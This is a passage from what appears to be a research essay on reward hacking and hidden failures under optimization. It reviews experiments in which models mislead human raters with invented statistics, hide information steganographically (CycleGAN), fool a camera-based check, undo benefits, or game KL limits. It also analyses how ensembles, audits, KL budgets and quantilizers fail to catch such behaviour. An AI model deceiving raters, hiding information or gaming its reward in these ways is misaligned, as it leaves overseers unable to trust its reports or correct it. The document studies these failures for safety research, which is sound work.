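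Experiments support the first half of this account, that visible failures disappear. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to find answers that a target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored low. They added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data as rejected examples, retrained the target from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer found such answers. Ordinary training against the improved reward models could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

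*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies four full rounds of retraining, with a gold model as the rater. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. Keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original state each time worked best. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some over-optimization.

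Those results are less encouraging than Gao and colleagues' earlier prediction. They calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add b·d·ln k to the gold score if a and b stayed constant and the distances added up. The peak over k rounds could then be k times as high as the peak over one. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the policies that continued from the previous round came closest to meeting these assumptions, but one such method over-optimized early and never recovered.

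Neither retraining experiment could show hidden failures building up. In Wolf and colleagues' study, the gold model defines what is good, so it can't miss a failure. Bukharin and colleagues searched for answers on which two reward models disagreed, so they would have missed a bad answer that both models scored highly.

The history of chatbots provides some informal evidence. Lambert recalls that in 2023 a version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, an ordinary way to stop a program. Users mocked such refusals, and the complaint soon faded. Excessive length has lasted longer. Lambert notes that average users prefer longer answers, which seem more thorough and trustworthy. Raters who share that preference won't mark long answers down, so retraining on their judgments won't correct the problem.

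Developers could avoid selecting for whatever fools raters by having the raters judge only a fixed collection of outcomes from news reports or fiction, never the AI's own results. The dialogue also considers this, but the same participant concludes that the problem remains because the AI can exploit the resulting reward model instead. The score is then frozen again, though its failures are at least often visible.

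### Audits, delays and better-informed raters

Raters can eventually use more than the digest. Auditors can measure the wells, the taps eventually run dry if the aquifer is drained, and raters can learn what a falling water table looks like. In the table, about one hidden failure remains after ten rounds if audits raise the chance of catching each one to 20% per round, compared with nine if they don't. Retraining would then remove hidden failures too, but more slowly.

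Rentschler and Roberts provide the best evidence for this reply. They repeated their long training run but gave the judge the true answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had 10% of the answers. With only 1%, accuracy declined slightly, but the collapse did not return. A town that properly audited one week in a hundred might therefore get much more protection than one would expect from so few audits.

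But mathematics problems are unusually easy to audit, because anyone who has the true answer can check in seconds whether a solution is correct. An audit of the town covers only what someone has thought to measure. If auditors check the accounts and the bus timetables but not the groundwater, they have almost no chance of catching the pumping, however often they visit.

If raters wait for consequences, they may have approved hundreds of digests from weeks in which the AI was pumping too much by the time the taps run dry. To correct the reward model, they must work out which earlier decisions caused the shortage and revise those judgments. If they mark down only the week without water, the reward model may learn only that dry taps are bad. Discovering a problem late also makes retraining harder. Wolf and colleagues found that heavily over-optimized policies were hard to recover, and a town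 can't restart from its original state as their best policies did, because an empty aquifer may take decades to refill.

Better-informed raters help most when the reward model gets the same information. Suppose an expert reads the well data and marks a digest down, but the reward model receives only the digest. It then has to score two nearly identical digests differently without the data that distinguishes them. Attaching the readings to every digest would fix this, provided the AI can't tamper with them.

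So the reply works for any problem that someone measures, or that people notice in time to fix. That could cover most of what matters in the town, since people have run waterworks for centuries and know many of the ways they fail. It covers much less if the AI can find harmful changes that no engineer has thought to look for.

### Several reward models at once

Another defense is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores developers combine, usually by averaging. If each model makes different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model raises the combined score only a little. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported promising results for this approach, but its experiments relied on labels from a gold model.

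Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random starting points and made five reward models from each copy. On a summarization task, the summary that a single reward model picked by best-of-n beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models from the same pretrained copy, and to 90% with five from different copies. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries, so all three figures may be too high.

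Ensembles of reward models did not correct errors that their members shared. About 8% of the answers in one preference dataset were in list form, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half were. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries left out numbers, presumably because this avoided getting them wrong. Individually, these outputs look fairly normal. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction once outputs move far from the training data.

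Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of the averaged score's error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the models' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging five models reduces the variance to 20% of a single model's. With ρ = 0.5, averaging five reduces it to 60%, averaging a hundred reduces it to 50.5%, and adding more never brings it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging over training runs reduces reward hacking. However, averaging can remove only the errors that differ between runs.

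Disagreement among reward models, which developers sometimes treat as a warning sign, doesn't reveal errors that all the models share. If all five overrate a digest by one point, the average is a point too high but the models still agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish an overrated digest from one that deserves the extra point. Telling them apart requires an outside check, but errors in the check look exactly like errors that all the reward models share. They therefore recommend two checks whose errors are unrelated. For the aquifer, these might be an automatic sensor and a hydrologist with a measuring tape.

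They also calculate an upper limit on how much quality a developer can lose by choosing the candidate with the best average score. With n candidates, the limit grows only with the square root of ln n, so going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by about 41%. However, the proof assumes that extreme errors are very rare, and the errors that matter most in the town may be the long-tailed kind that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about.

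Ensembles also failed in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. Averaging the verdicts of four judges from different model families made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed while the reward rose. Providing true answers for 1% of the problems helped more than adding three judges. Similarly, five reward models that all rely on the town's digest lack the same information about the groundwater, so a sensor in one well would help more than a sixth reward model.

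### Accepting the first adequate result

An AI could also search less hard by satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one. Armstrong illustrated the advantage with his siren worlds, which pass every inspection but are terrible underneath. Suppose that one possible world in 10^100 is acceptable, one in 10^120 is a siren world, and a siren world always looks better than an acceptable one. If someone examines worlds at random and takes the best-looking one, whether they choose a siren world depends on how many they examine.

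| Worlds examined | Chance of finding an acceptable world | Chance that the best-looking world is a siren world |
|---|---|---|
| 10^100 | 63% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 10^102 | almost 100% | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10^120 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10^122 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Choosing the best of the worlds examined is safe up to a certain number of worlds and disastrous beyond it. Someone who instead stops at the first world to pass inspection has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of choosing a siren world, and doesn't have to decide in advance how many to examine. When a commenter suggested this rule, Armstrong agreed that it was better than his original plan of limiting the number examined.

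A commenter correctly pointed out that examining fewer worlds doesn't change the ratio of siren worlds to acceptable ones, so it shouldn't make the first one found any safer. But the danger in Armstrong's example comes from ranking the worlds, which lets a single siren world beat any number of acceptable ones. A more serious objection is that he assumed the ratio. If siren worlds were as common as acceptable ones, the first world to pass would be a siren world half the time. Anyone relying on satisficing therefore needs a reason to think that most options that pass inspection are good.

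There is some reason to expect an adequate plan to turn out well if it is drawn from options that people might plausibly have chosen. A commenter suggested that Armstrong was implicitly giving more weight to plausible worlds, which tend to be better than random ones because people act to bring about what they want. This supports having the AI draw its plans from ordinary human behavior, and connects satisficing with limits on how far a policy may depart from a reference model. But a capable AI doesn't search for plans at random, so the first adequate plan it finds may be one that a random search would almost never reach.

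The standard must also be low enough that real weeks, with their burst pipes and carnivals, can meet it. If the AI must find a week that scores higher than any real one, the first week that qualifies could be staged. If the standard is the score of a typical past week, leaving the town alone will often meet it.

Satisficing offers much less protection against ordinary hidden harm. Staging a town would take an elaborate and very unusual plan, but towns pump groundwater all the time. If one in ten plans that keep the taps running in a drought overdraws the aquifer, an AI that picks one of these plans at random will overdraw it in about one drought in ten. An AI that picks the plan that makes the drought look most ordinary will probably overdraw it more often, because pumping avoids the rationing that raters would notice.

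## Experiments in which results looked normal and were not

The example of an aquifer being drained while the weekly digest stays dull is a thought experiment. A full test would need a learned score that favors the familiar, strong optimization against that score, people who check the results, and a world with parts that the score can't measure and the people can't see. Existing experiments seem to have at most two or three of these, and they use networks, formulas or people as the judge.

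### A photograph hidden in a map

In the clearest case, both the optimizer and the judge were neural networks. CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps and back. It learns from a pile of photographs and a pile of maps, and nobody has to say which map belongs to which photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 of each. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.)

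The training involves two translators. F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Two more networks, called discriminators, serve as judges. One learns what real maps look like and the other what real photographs look like, and each translator does better when its images pass for real ones. The rest of the score comes from a round trip:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

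The first term measures how much a photograph changes when F turns it into a map and G turns it back. The second does the same for a map, and smaller values are better. So F has to produce maps that look ordinary, and G has to be able to recover the photograph from them.

An ordinary street map can't meet both demands, because it shows a building as a plain gray shape, and a vast number of photographs fit the same map, with different roof colors or with trees in different places. Yet when Chu and colleagues gave the system a photograph it had not seen in training, it reproduced the exact pattern of black dots on a white roof, rather than just a plausible roof, although the intermediate map showed that roof as solid gray. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of images.

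The information about the dots was in the map. When the researchers increased the contrast between neighboring pixels, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty, and it stood out in comparison with a real map treated the same way. Such a pattern can hold 10,000 bits, or about 200 words of text, in a patch of 100 by 100 pixels if each pixel can take either of two shades that people can't tell apart.

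Chu and colleagues then added random noise to the maps to see what information G used. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to see, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. But smooth noise, which shifts neighboring pixels together, made little difference. G therefore got most of its information about the photograph from the fine pattern, and much less from the streets and buildings that a person would see.

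The code is complicated. The researchers pasted a tree onto a grass field in two different places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. But the change made by one tree spread far beyond the tree's location, and when they added it to the map of an entirely different place, G didn't reliably draw a tree. They could also make G produce any aerial photograph they chose from almost any map, by making an adjustment to the map that was too small to see. The necessary adjustment shrank as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while F was learning to write them. Nobody designed the code; it developed because the round trip rewarded both translators for it.

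This fits the conditions for hidden change set out earlier. The round-trip requirement rewards the pattern, the discriminator doesn't penalize it enough to prevent it, and the networks are capable enough to produce it. Continually retraining the discriminators did not remove the pattern. As in the toy model's drought, no honest option satisfies both requirements, so optimization strongly favors a dishonest one if the optimizer can find it.

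The experiment doesn't fully test the claim because it involves no people, no world outside the image, and no harm. Its judge, the discriminator, also had a better chance of detecting what was hidden than the town's raters do. It received the whole map, including the hidden pattern, and a better discriminator could have learned that real maps don't have one. The town's digest contains no information about the groundwater, so raters can't learn about it by reading the digest more closely.

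Chu and colleagues suggest two remedies but test neither in the paper. One is to give the map an extra channel besides its colors, where F could store the additional information without hiding it. The equivalent in the town would be a section of the digest where the AI can report unusual measures without losing score. The other is to stop the networks from hiding information, which might force them to learn more meaningful links between photographs and maps. Compressing every map before G receives it would be an easy way to try this, since JPEG compression broke the existing code. But networks trained with the compression in place might learn a code that survives it.

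### A vase rescued and then broken

The agent that rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to break had nowhere to hide anything. It undid its own good work because of how Krakovna and colleagues had defined normal. At each step, the agent received

r − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has departed from a baseline, and β sets the weight of that penalty. In the versions that went wrong, the baseline was the state the world would have reached by then if the agent had done nothing from the start. In that imagined world the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure for as long as it stays intact.

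The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and had 20 steps in all. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the vase would have broken at step 5 and the agent loses one point for each later step at which the vase is intact. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone loses 15 points and finishes with 35. An agent that puts it back on the belt, so that it breaks after step 8, loses only 3 points and finishes with 47, which is 12 more than if it had left the vase alone.

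A badly chosen β doesn't explain the result, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that led to the best behavior by a measure the agent was not given. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 means ideal behavior and 0 means breaking the vase, so the penalty meant to prevent damage had caused it.

The fix is to update the baseline at every step, comparing the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the 50 points. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so leaving it alone brings no penalty and putting it back would be a new departure from the baseline.

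This needs one refinement, because a vase on the belt takes a few steps to break. Comparing only the present states would reveal nothing wrong when the agent puts the vase back, and by the time the vase broke, the broken vase would be part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated the future of both situations with the agent idle and compared the results. With this change, the agent left the vase safe under every version of the penalty.

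Two versions avoided the problem even with the old baseline, because they penalized only what the agent could not reverse. The agent could always put the vase back, so rescuing it brought no penalty that the agent could remove by undoing the rescue. But with one of these versions, the agent disabled an off switch in another simulation, and the other version did not distinguish a harmless push of a box from a push into a corner, where the box was permanently stuck. With the old baseline, each of the eight versions failed at least one of the paper's four simulations.

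The new baseline has a flaw too, because it doesn't penalize damage that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled. If the town's treatment plant would flood after an hour without attention, an AI could, without penalty, ruin anything in the building that the flood would have ruined.

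Undoing a benefit removes the change itself, while hiding a change removes only the signs of it. The vase ended up broken, just as it would have without the agent, and the researchers based the penalty on the complete state of a tiny world that they could simulate perfectly.

Better measurement also affects the two problems differently. If the digest included the wells, pumping would be harder to hide. But if it included how many patients recover, an AI penalized for departing from the expected course would have a new reason to undo the recoveries it had caused. A changing baseline fixes this second problem but doesn't protect an aquifer that no one measures.

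The simulation is good evidence that a penalty for looking abnormal can reward damage. But it has no raters or learned score, and its agent could not have hidden anything from the penalty calculation.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

People are easier to fool than a perfect simulation. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgments of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters saw one camera angle and couldn't judge depth. As in the town example, what people saw satisfied them while the task went undone. But this is a single anecdote, and the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it by adding visual cues for depth.

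In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often something like this happens with language models. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, or a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages.

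In the other task, a model wrote programs. Pilot raters had checked programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem.

Real people then judged outputs from the models before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

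| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

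Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how much more convincing the wrong outputs became. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance after training.

The raters used the full three minutes on passages from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, so their errors did not come from rushing. Their comments help explain the errors. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. The trained model stuck to its answer and invented statistics that sounded authoritative. Its programs were harder to follow, so the raters relied on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests,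 compared with 58.3% for the original model's more readable attempt.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for real correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less, so the fault lay in the reward. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on this model, although a similar detector had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

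### What a failed replication changes

These results looked like strong evidence that ordinary reward training teaches models to mislead. *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* gives good reasons to doubt that evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had meant to build on the work, but noticed that the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

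The cause was in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them off after fewer than 500. When the team checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, they found that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

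Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model. They gave both the model and its reward model the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. To see which change mattered, they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other two changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose.

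The replication covers only one of the three setups and doesn't repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the repaired model. In the programming task, training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect there. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

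Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They note that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have to accept this. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. This describes many raters fairly, but the defense is harder to reconcile with the original paper, which presents the training as standard practice and, according to the critique, mentions neither limitation.

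The passage results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, and are more useful as an accidental experiment on missing information. A reward model that scores arguments about a passage it is not given is in much the same position as one that scores digests about a town it cannot observe. Without the passage, training improved the argument but not the answer. When the passage was available, optimizing for the same kind of reward improved the answer.

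This supports the idea that hidden failures depend on what the score leaves out, but it doesn't isolate that cause. The model being trained couldn't see most of the passage either, so it had no honest way to do well, whereas an AI that runs the waterworks knows the level of the wells. A closer test would use a reward model that lacks the passage to train a model that can see all of it, and neither team ran that test.

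The human raters had the passage in front of them, but they had only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. Similarly, raters who received the well readings with the town's digest could still miss a problem if the readings ran to forty pages.

A model can also win approval with statements that are true but misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after training on human feedback and counts four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, and all four kinds became substantially more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. Paltering would work well for the town's AI, because "Water supply normal, no interruptions" can be true while the aquifer empties.

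In all of these experiments, the raters judged whether an answer was correct or satisfying, so the training did not reward familiarity itself. Every fault was in the text or program the raters had been given. The experiments are evidence about the general risk of optimizing for a hurried judge, but they don't show whether people are as easy to fool about what is ordinary.

### Faces that look more real than real ones

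Psychologists have tested something closer to that with faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed 124 adults a mix of faces and asked whether each was a real person or computer-generated. Half were real photographs, and half came from the image generator StyleGAN2. Generators of this type learn by competing against a second network that tries to tell their faces from real ones, as *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* explains. The generated faces, like CycleGAN's maps, were therefore optimized against a learned judge of what looks real.

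Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real faces to be human. The three faces that they most often judged to be human were all generated. Participants could tell the two groups apart to some extent, but they tended to mislabel them.

All of these faces were White. Miller and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment that included non-White faces. In that experiment, people judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of the real ones. For non-White faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, so the effect disappeared. About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were White, and Miller and colleagues suspect that the generator learned the common features of White faces especially well.

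Their explanation starts from a theory that people perceive each face by how much it differs from an average face. Faces near the average are the most numerous. They tend to seem familiar and attractive, and they are hard to remember because so many others resemble them. A generator biased toward the most common features of its training data should produce faces closer to the average than real faces are.

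To check this, Miller and colleagues had another 610 people rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that some were generated. They did rate the generated faces as more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable. This is a milder form of the coin-tossing result, because the generated faces had less of the oddity that ordinarily makes real faces vary.

Averageness doesn't seem to have fooled people directly, since it had no detectable effect on whether they thought a face was human once the analysis accounted for the other qualities. Familiarity had a detectable but modest effect. Three qualities pushed people toward the wrong answer, with a combined effect of 0.67 on a standardized scale. Well-proportioned features contributed 0.47, familiarity 0.11 and being forgettable 0.10 (the sum differs slightly because of rounding). Average faces tend to have these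 qualities, so averageness may still have had an indirect effect through them. But the analysis is correlational, so it can't show which quality caused the errors.

A simple program given only the 14 average ratings for each face classified 94% of the faces correctly, so people had the information they needed. Participants noticed the relevant qualities but drew the wrong conclusion from some of them, apparently because they expected a fake to look strange. Those who made the most mistakes about generated faces also tended to be the most confident. If the town's raters have the same expectation, they will look for staging in the weeks with goats on the bus route, and a suspiciously smooth week may seem the most genuine to them.

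Later research makes the effect look less general. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants judged real faces to be real more often than Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces made by a diffusion model. The real faces were also less distinctive than the generated ones. The paper cites other recent evidence that closeness to the average doesn't reliably predict how real a generated face looks. Voices haven't shown the effect so far either. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that the clones were convincing, but people did not judge them to be human more often than real voices.

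These results may conflict because a generator has to favor typical faces before its output can look more real than real faces. One possible reason the first of these papers gives for its result is that diffusion models produce more varied faces. Optimizing for a familiarity score would push an AI toward the typical, so the StyleGAN2 result may be the better guide to the town. But the studies also used different faces and participants, and nobody has varied how strongly a generator favors the typical while keeping everything else the same.

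In Miller and colleagues' experiment, people made a judgment close to familiarity, but the faces weren't optimized against their answers, because StyleGAN2 was trained against a network. Some of the realism also came from human selection, since faces with obvious faults were removed beforehand. Miller and colleagues defend this on the ground that people who use such faces online do the same. The only thing concealed was that the person didn't exist, which nobody could prove by looking at a single photograph.

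The participants also didn't know anyone in the pictures. They could compare each face only with their general idea of faces, and that comparison favors average faces. Residents who read the town's digest know which bus is always late and who complains at council meetings, so a week's digest that mentions neither might bother them more than it would a rater hired from somewhere else.

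## Limiting how far a system may depart from ordinary behavior

Developers can also limit how far an AI departs from what people ordinarily do, instead of relying on a score for how normal the results look. For the town, they would record how engineers have run the pumps, the buses and the clinic, train a reference model to predict those decisions, and penalize the AI for deciding differently. The penalty applies even to instructions that never appear in the weekly digest. If no engineer has ever run the pumps at full power all night, an AI that does so is penalized even though no rater finds out.

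Limiting how far a system may depart from ordinary behavior removes some, but not all, of the incentive for hidden change. Rare actions can still become common if the limit is loose, and a model of ordinary behavior can mispredict what people would do. A long series of ordinary actions can also leave the town in a very unusual state.

### What a KL penalty rewards

The most common limit is the KL penalty, whose strength is β. Writing out its definition splits it into two parts:

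−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · E[ln π_ref] + β · H(π)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over what the policy does. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its behavior is more random.

The log-likelihood part scores familiarity and, on its own, would favor the single likeliest output, such as 100 heads in a row from the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The entropy part offsets this preference by rewarding randomness. A policy that always produces 100 heads has a log-likelihood of −51.1 and no entropy, for a total of −51.1. A policy that imitates the coin has an average log-likelihood of −67.3 and an entropy of 67.3, for a total of zero, the highest possible. An AI with only this reward would therefore give the town its usual number of burst pipes and carnivals. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized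 Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that if the reference model assigns every action the same probability, only the entropy part matters.

Once the AI has another reward, the penalty restrains outputs equally whether they score high for good or bad reasons. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a mixture of what people want and something spurious. The best policy under a KL penalty then favors outputs that score well on either part. In one of the paper's examples, training lowers the share of outputs that people would accept, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptance well.

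### How much a KL budget allows

Developers can also set a budget, a maximum KL divergence, instead of a penalty. If an event has probability p under the reference model, a budget of B nats lets the policy raise it to the probability q at which

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = B

With a budget of 1 nat, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to just under 10%. With 10 nats it can rise to 76%, and with 13.8 nats the event can become certain.

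The limit is this loose because KL divergence is an average. A policy that brings the event about 9.5% of the time has made it 95,000 times as likely, which adds about 11.5 nats each time the event happens. Averaged over all occasions, that adds only about 1.09 nats, and making everything else slightly less likely subtracts 0.09, for a total of about 1 nat. Actual training can go far beyond such limits. Wolf and colleagues measured divergences of about 200 nats in their retraining experiments, enough to make an event certain when its original chance was 1 in 10^86.

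The limit is absolute only for events that the reference model considers impossible. Their log-likelihood is minus infinity, so no finite budget allows them.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits each action separately instead of limiting an average. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarized in its 2015 announcement *New paper*. The AI starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

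If an AI picks at random from the top fraction q of the engineers' usual decisions, ranked by its score, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm can't rise by more than that factor either. Suppose the engineers' decisions cause an average of $1,000 of unnoticed damage a week. An AI that picks from the top tenth causes at most $10,000 a week on average, however badly its score measures damage. It takes a one-in-a-million action at most 1 time in 100,000. Its KL divergence from the engineers is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, but an AI limited only to that KL divergence could take the same action 20% of the time.

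A quantilizer protects well against bizarre plans but poorly against harmful plans that are common. In the earlier drought example, one in ten of the plans that keep the taps running overdraws the aquifer. If the plans that overdraw it also make the drought look most ordinary, they fill the top tenth, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 overdraws the aquifer in every drought.

The guarantee also weakens with repetition. A factor of ten each week becomes a factor of 10^52 over a year, which offers no protection. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Choosing once from a distribution of year-long plans would keep the factor at ten, but someone would have to know how likely engineers are to follow each plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for small, fully specified worlds.

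*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to states of the world. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. It loses little on average if only a small fraction of states have misleading rewards. In the town, this requires most normal-looking outcomes to be as good as they look, as satisficing also did.

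Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with flawed rewards. One was a pinball game in which a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human games. In all three environments, they did better on the true measure than agents that maximized the flawed reward. But imitating all the human games did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the environments, and in the third only the most selective quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation.

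Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if the flawed reward can underestimate an action's true value without limit. The guarantee applied in only one of the three environments, Pinball, and quantilizers did not do especially well there. One reason may be that Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the top games.

### When the reference model is an imitation

The town's developers have only a model trained on the engineers' past decisions, not the engineers' real probabilities. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail because of the difference between the two.

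Suppose an engineer would never open a certain sluice, and the model has been trained on 1,000 nights when it stayed closed. The model might still reasonably assign a 1 in 1,000 chance to the sluice opening tonight. That prediction is very accurate, since the engineer's behavior differs from it by only 0.001 nats. But an AI that is certain to open the sluice tonight departs from the model by only 6.9 nats, even though its departure from the engineer is infinite. A budget of 10 nats would therefore allow the AI to open the sluice if developers measured from the model, but not if they measured from the engineer.

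The problem is worst for simple behavior in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. Adding a clause to a program that predicts the engineers well can make it switch to some other behavior once a particular event has happened. Until then, the original and modified programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favor one over the other, and the longer program loses weight only for its extra length.

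If the clause takes 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the original's weight. When the event happens, the imitator assigns the new behavior a probability of about one in a million, even if no engineer would ever behave that way. An AI can then adopt the behavior while departing from the imitator by 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Nearly all of that departure occurs at the start, because the imitator soon assigns a high probability to the new behavior continuing.

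Theorem 1 makes this exact. Let E be an event that has never happened before, U the utility function that the AI maximizes, and v any value below the best the AI could expect to achieve. Once E happens, some policy achieves more than v while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) bits

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through possible policies and a few other instructions. In the proof, the added clause is "once E has happened, search for a policy worth more than v and follow it", and the four terms together give the length of that clause.

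A real clause would be longer than 20 bits, but its length doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has. More data matters only because it already includes the simple novelties, such as the first week without rain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest novelty still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers could therefore loosen the KL budget only extremely slowly as their imitator improved.

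The theorem matters if nearly maximal utility is dangerous, as it is when the utility function leaves out something important. It also concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody could build, and real imitators can make the opposite mistake. Rudner and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate demonstrations of robotic tasks. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the networks became more certain of their predictions instead of less, so the KL penalty pushed the robots strongly toward bad guesses. Such an imitator would constrain a system too tightly in a new situation, which doesn't help if the imitator is wrong about what an engineer would do.

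### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether the argument applies to real systems, Cohen and colleagues trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model without preference training, played the student and also served as the reference model. The teacher's reward was a small sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies were. The team set a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, rather than a penalty.

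With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student usually sent an empty reply, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it used almost all 10 nats trying to. As in the proof, it used most of the nats early. After a few silent turns, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more silence, so continuing used almost no more nats.

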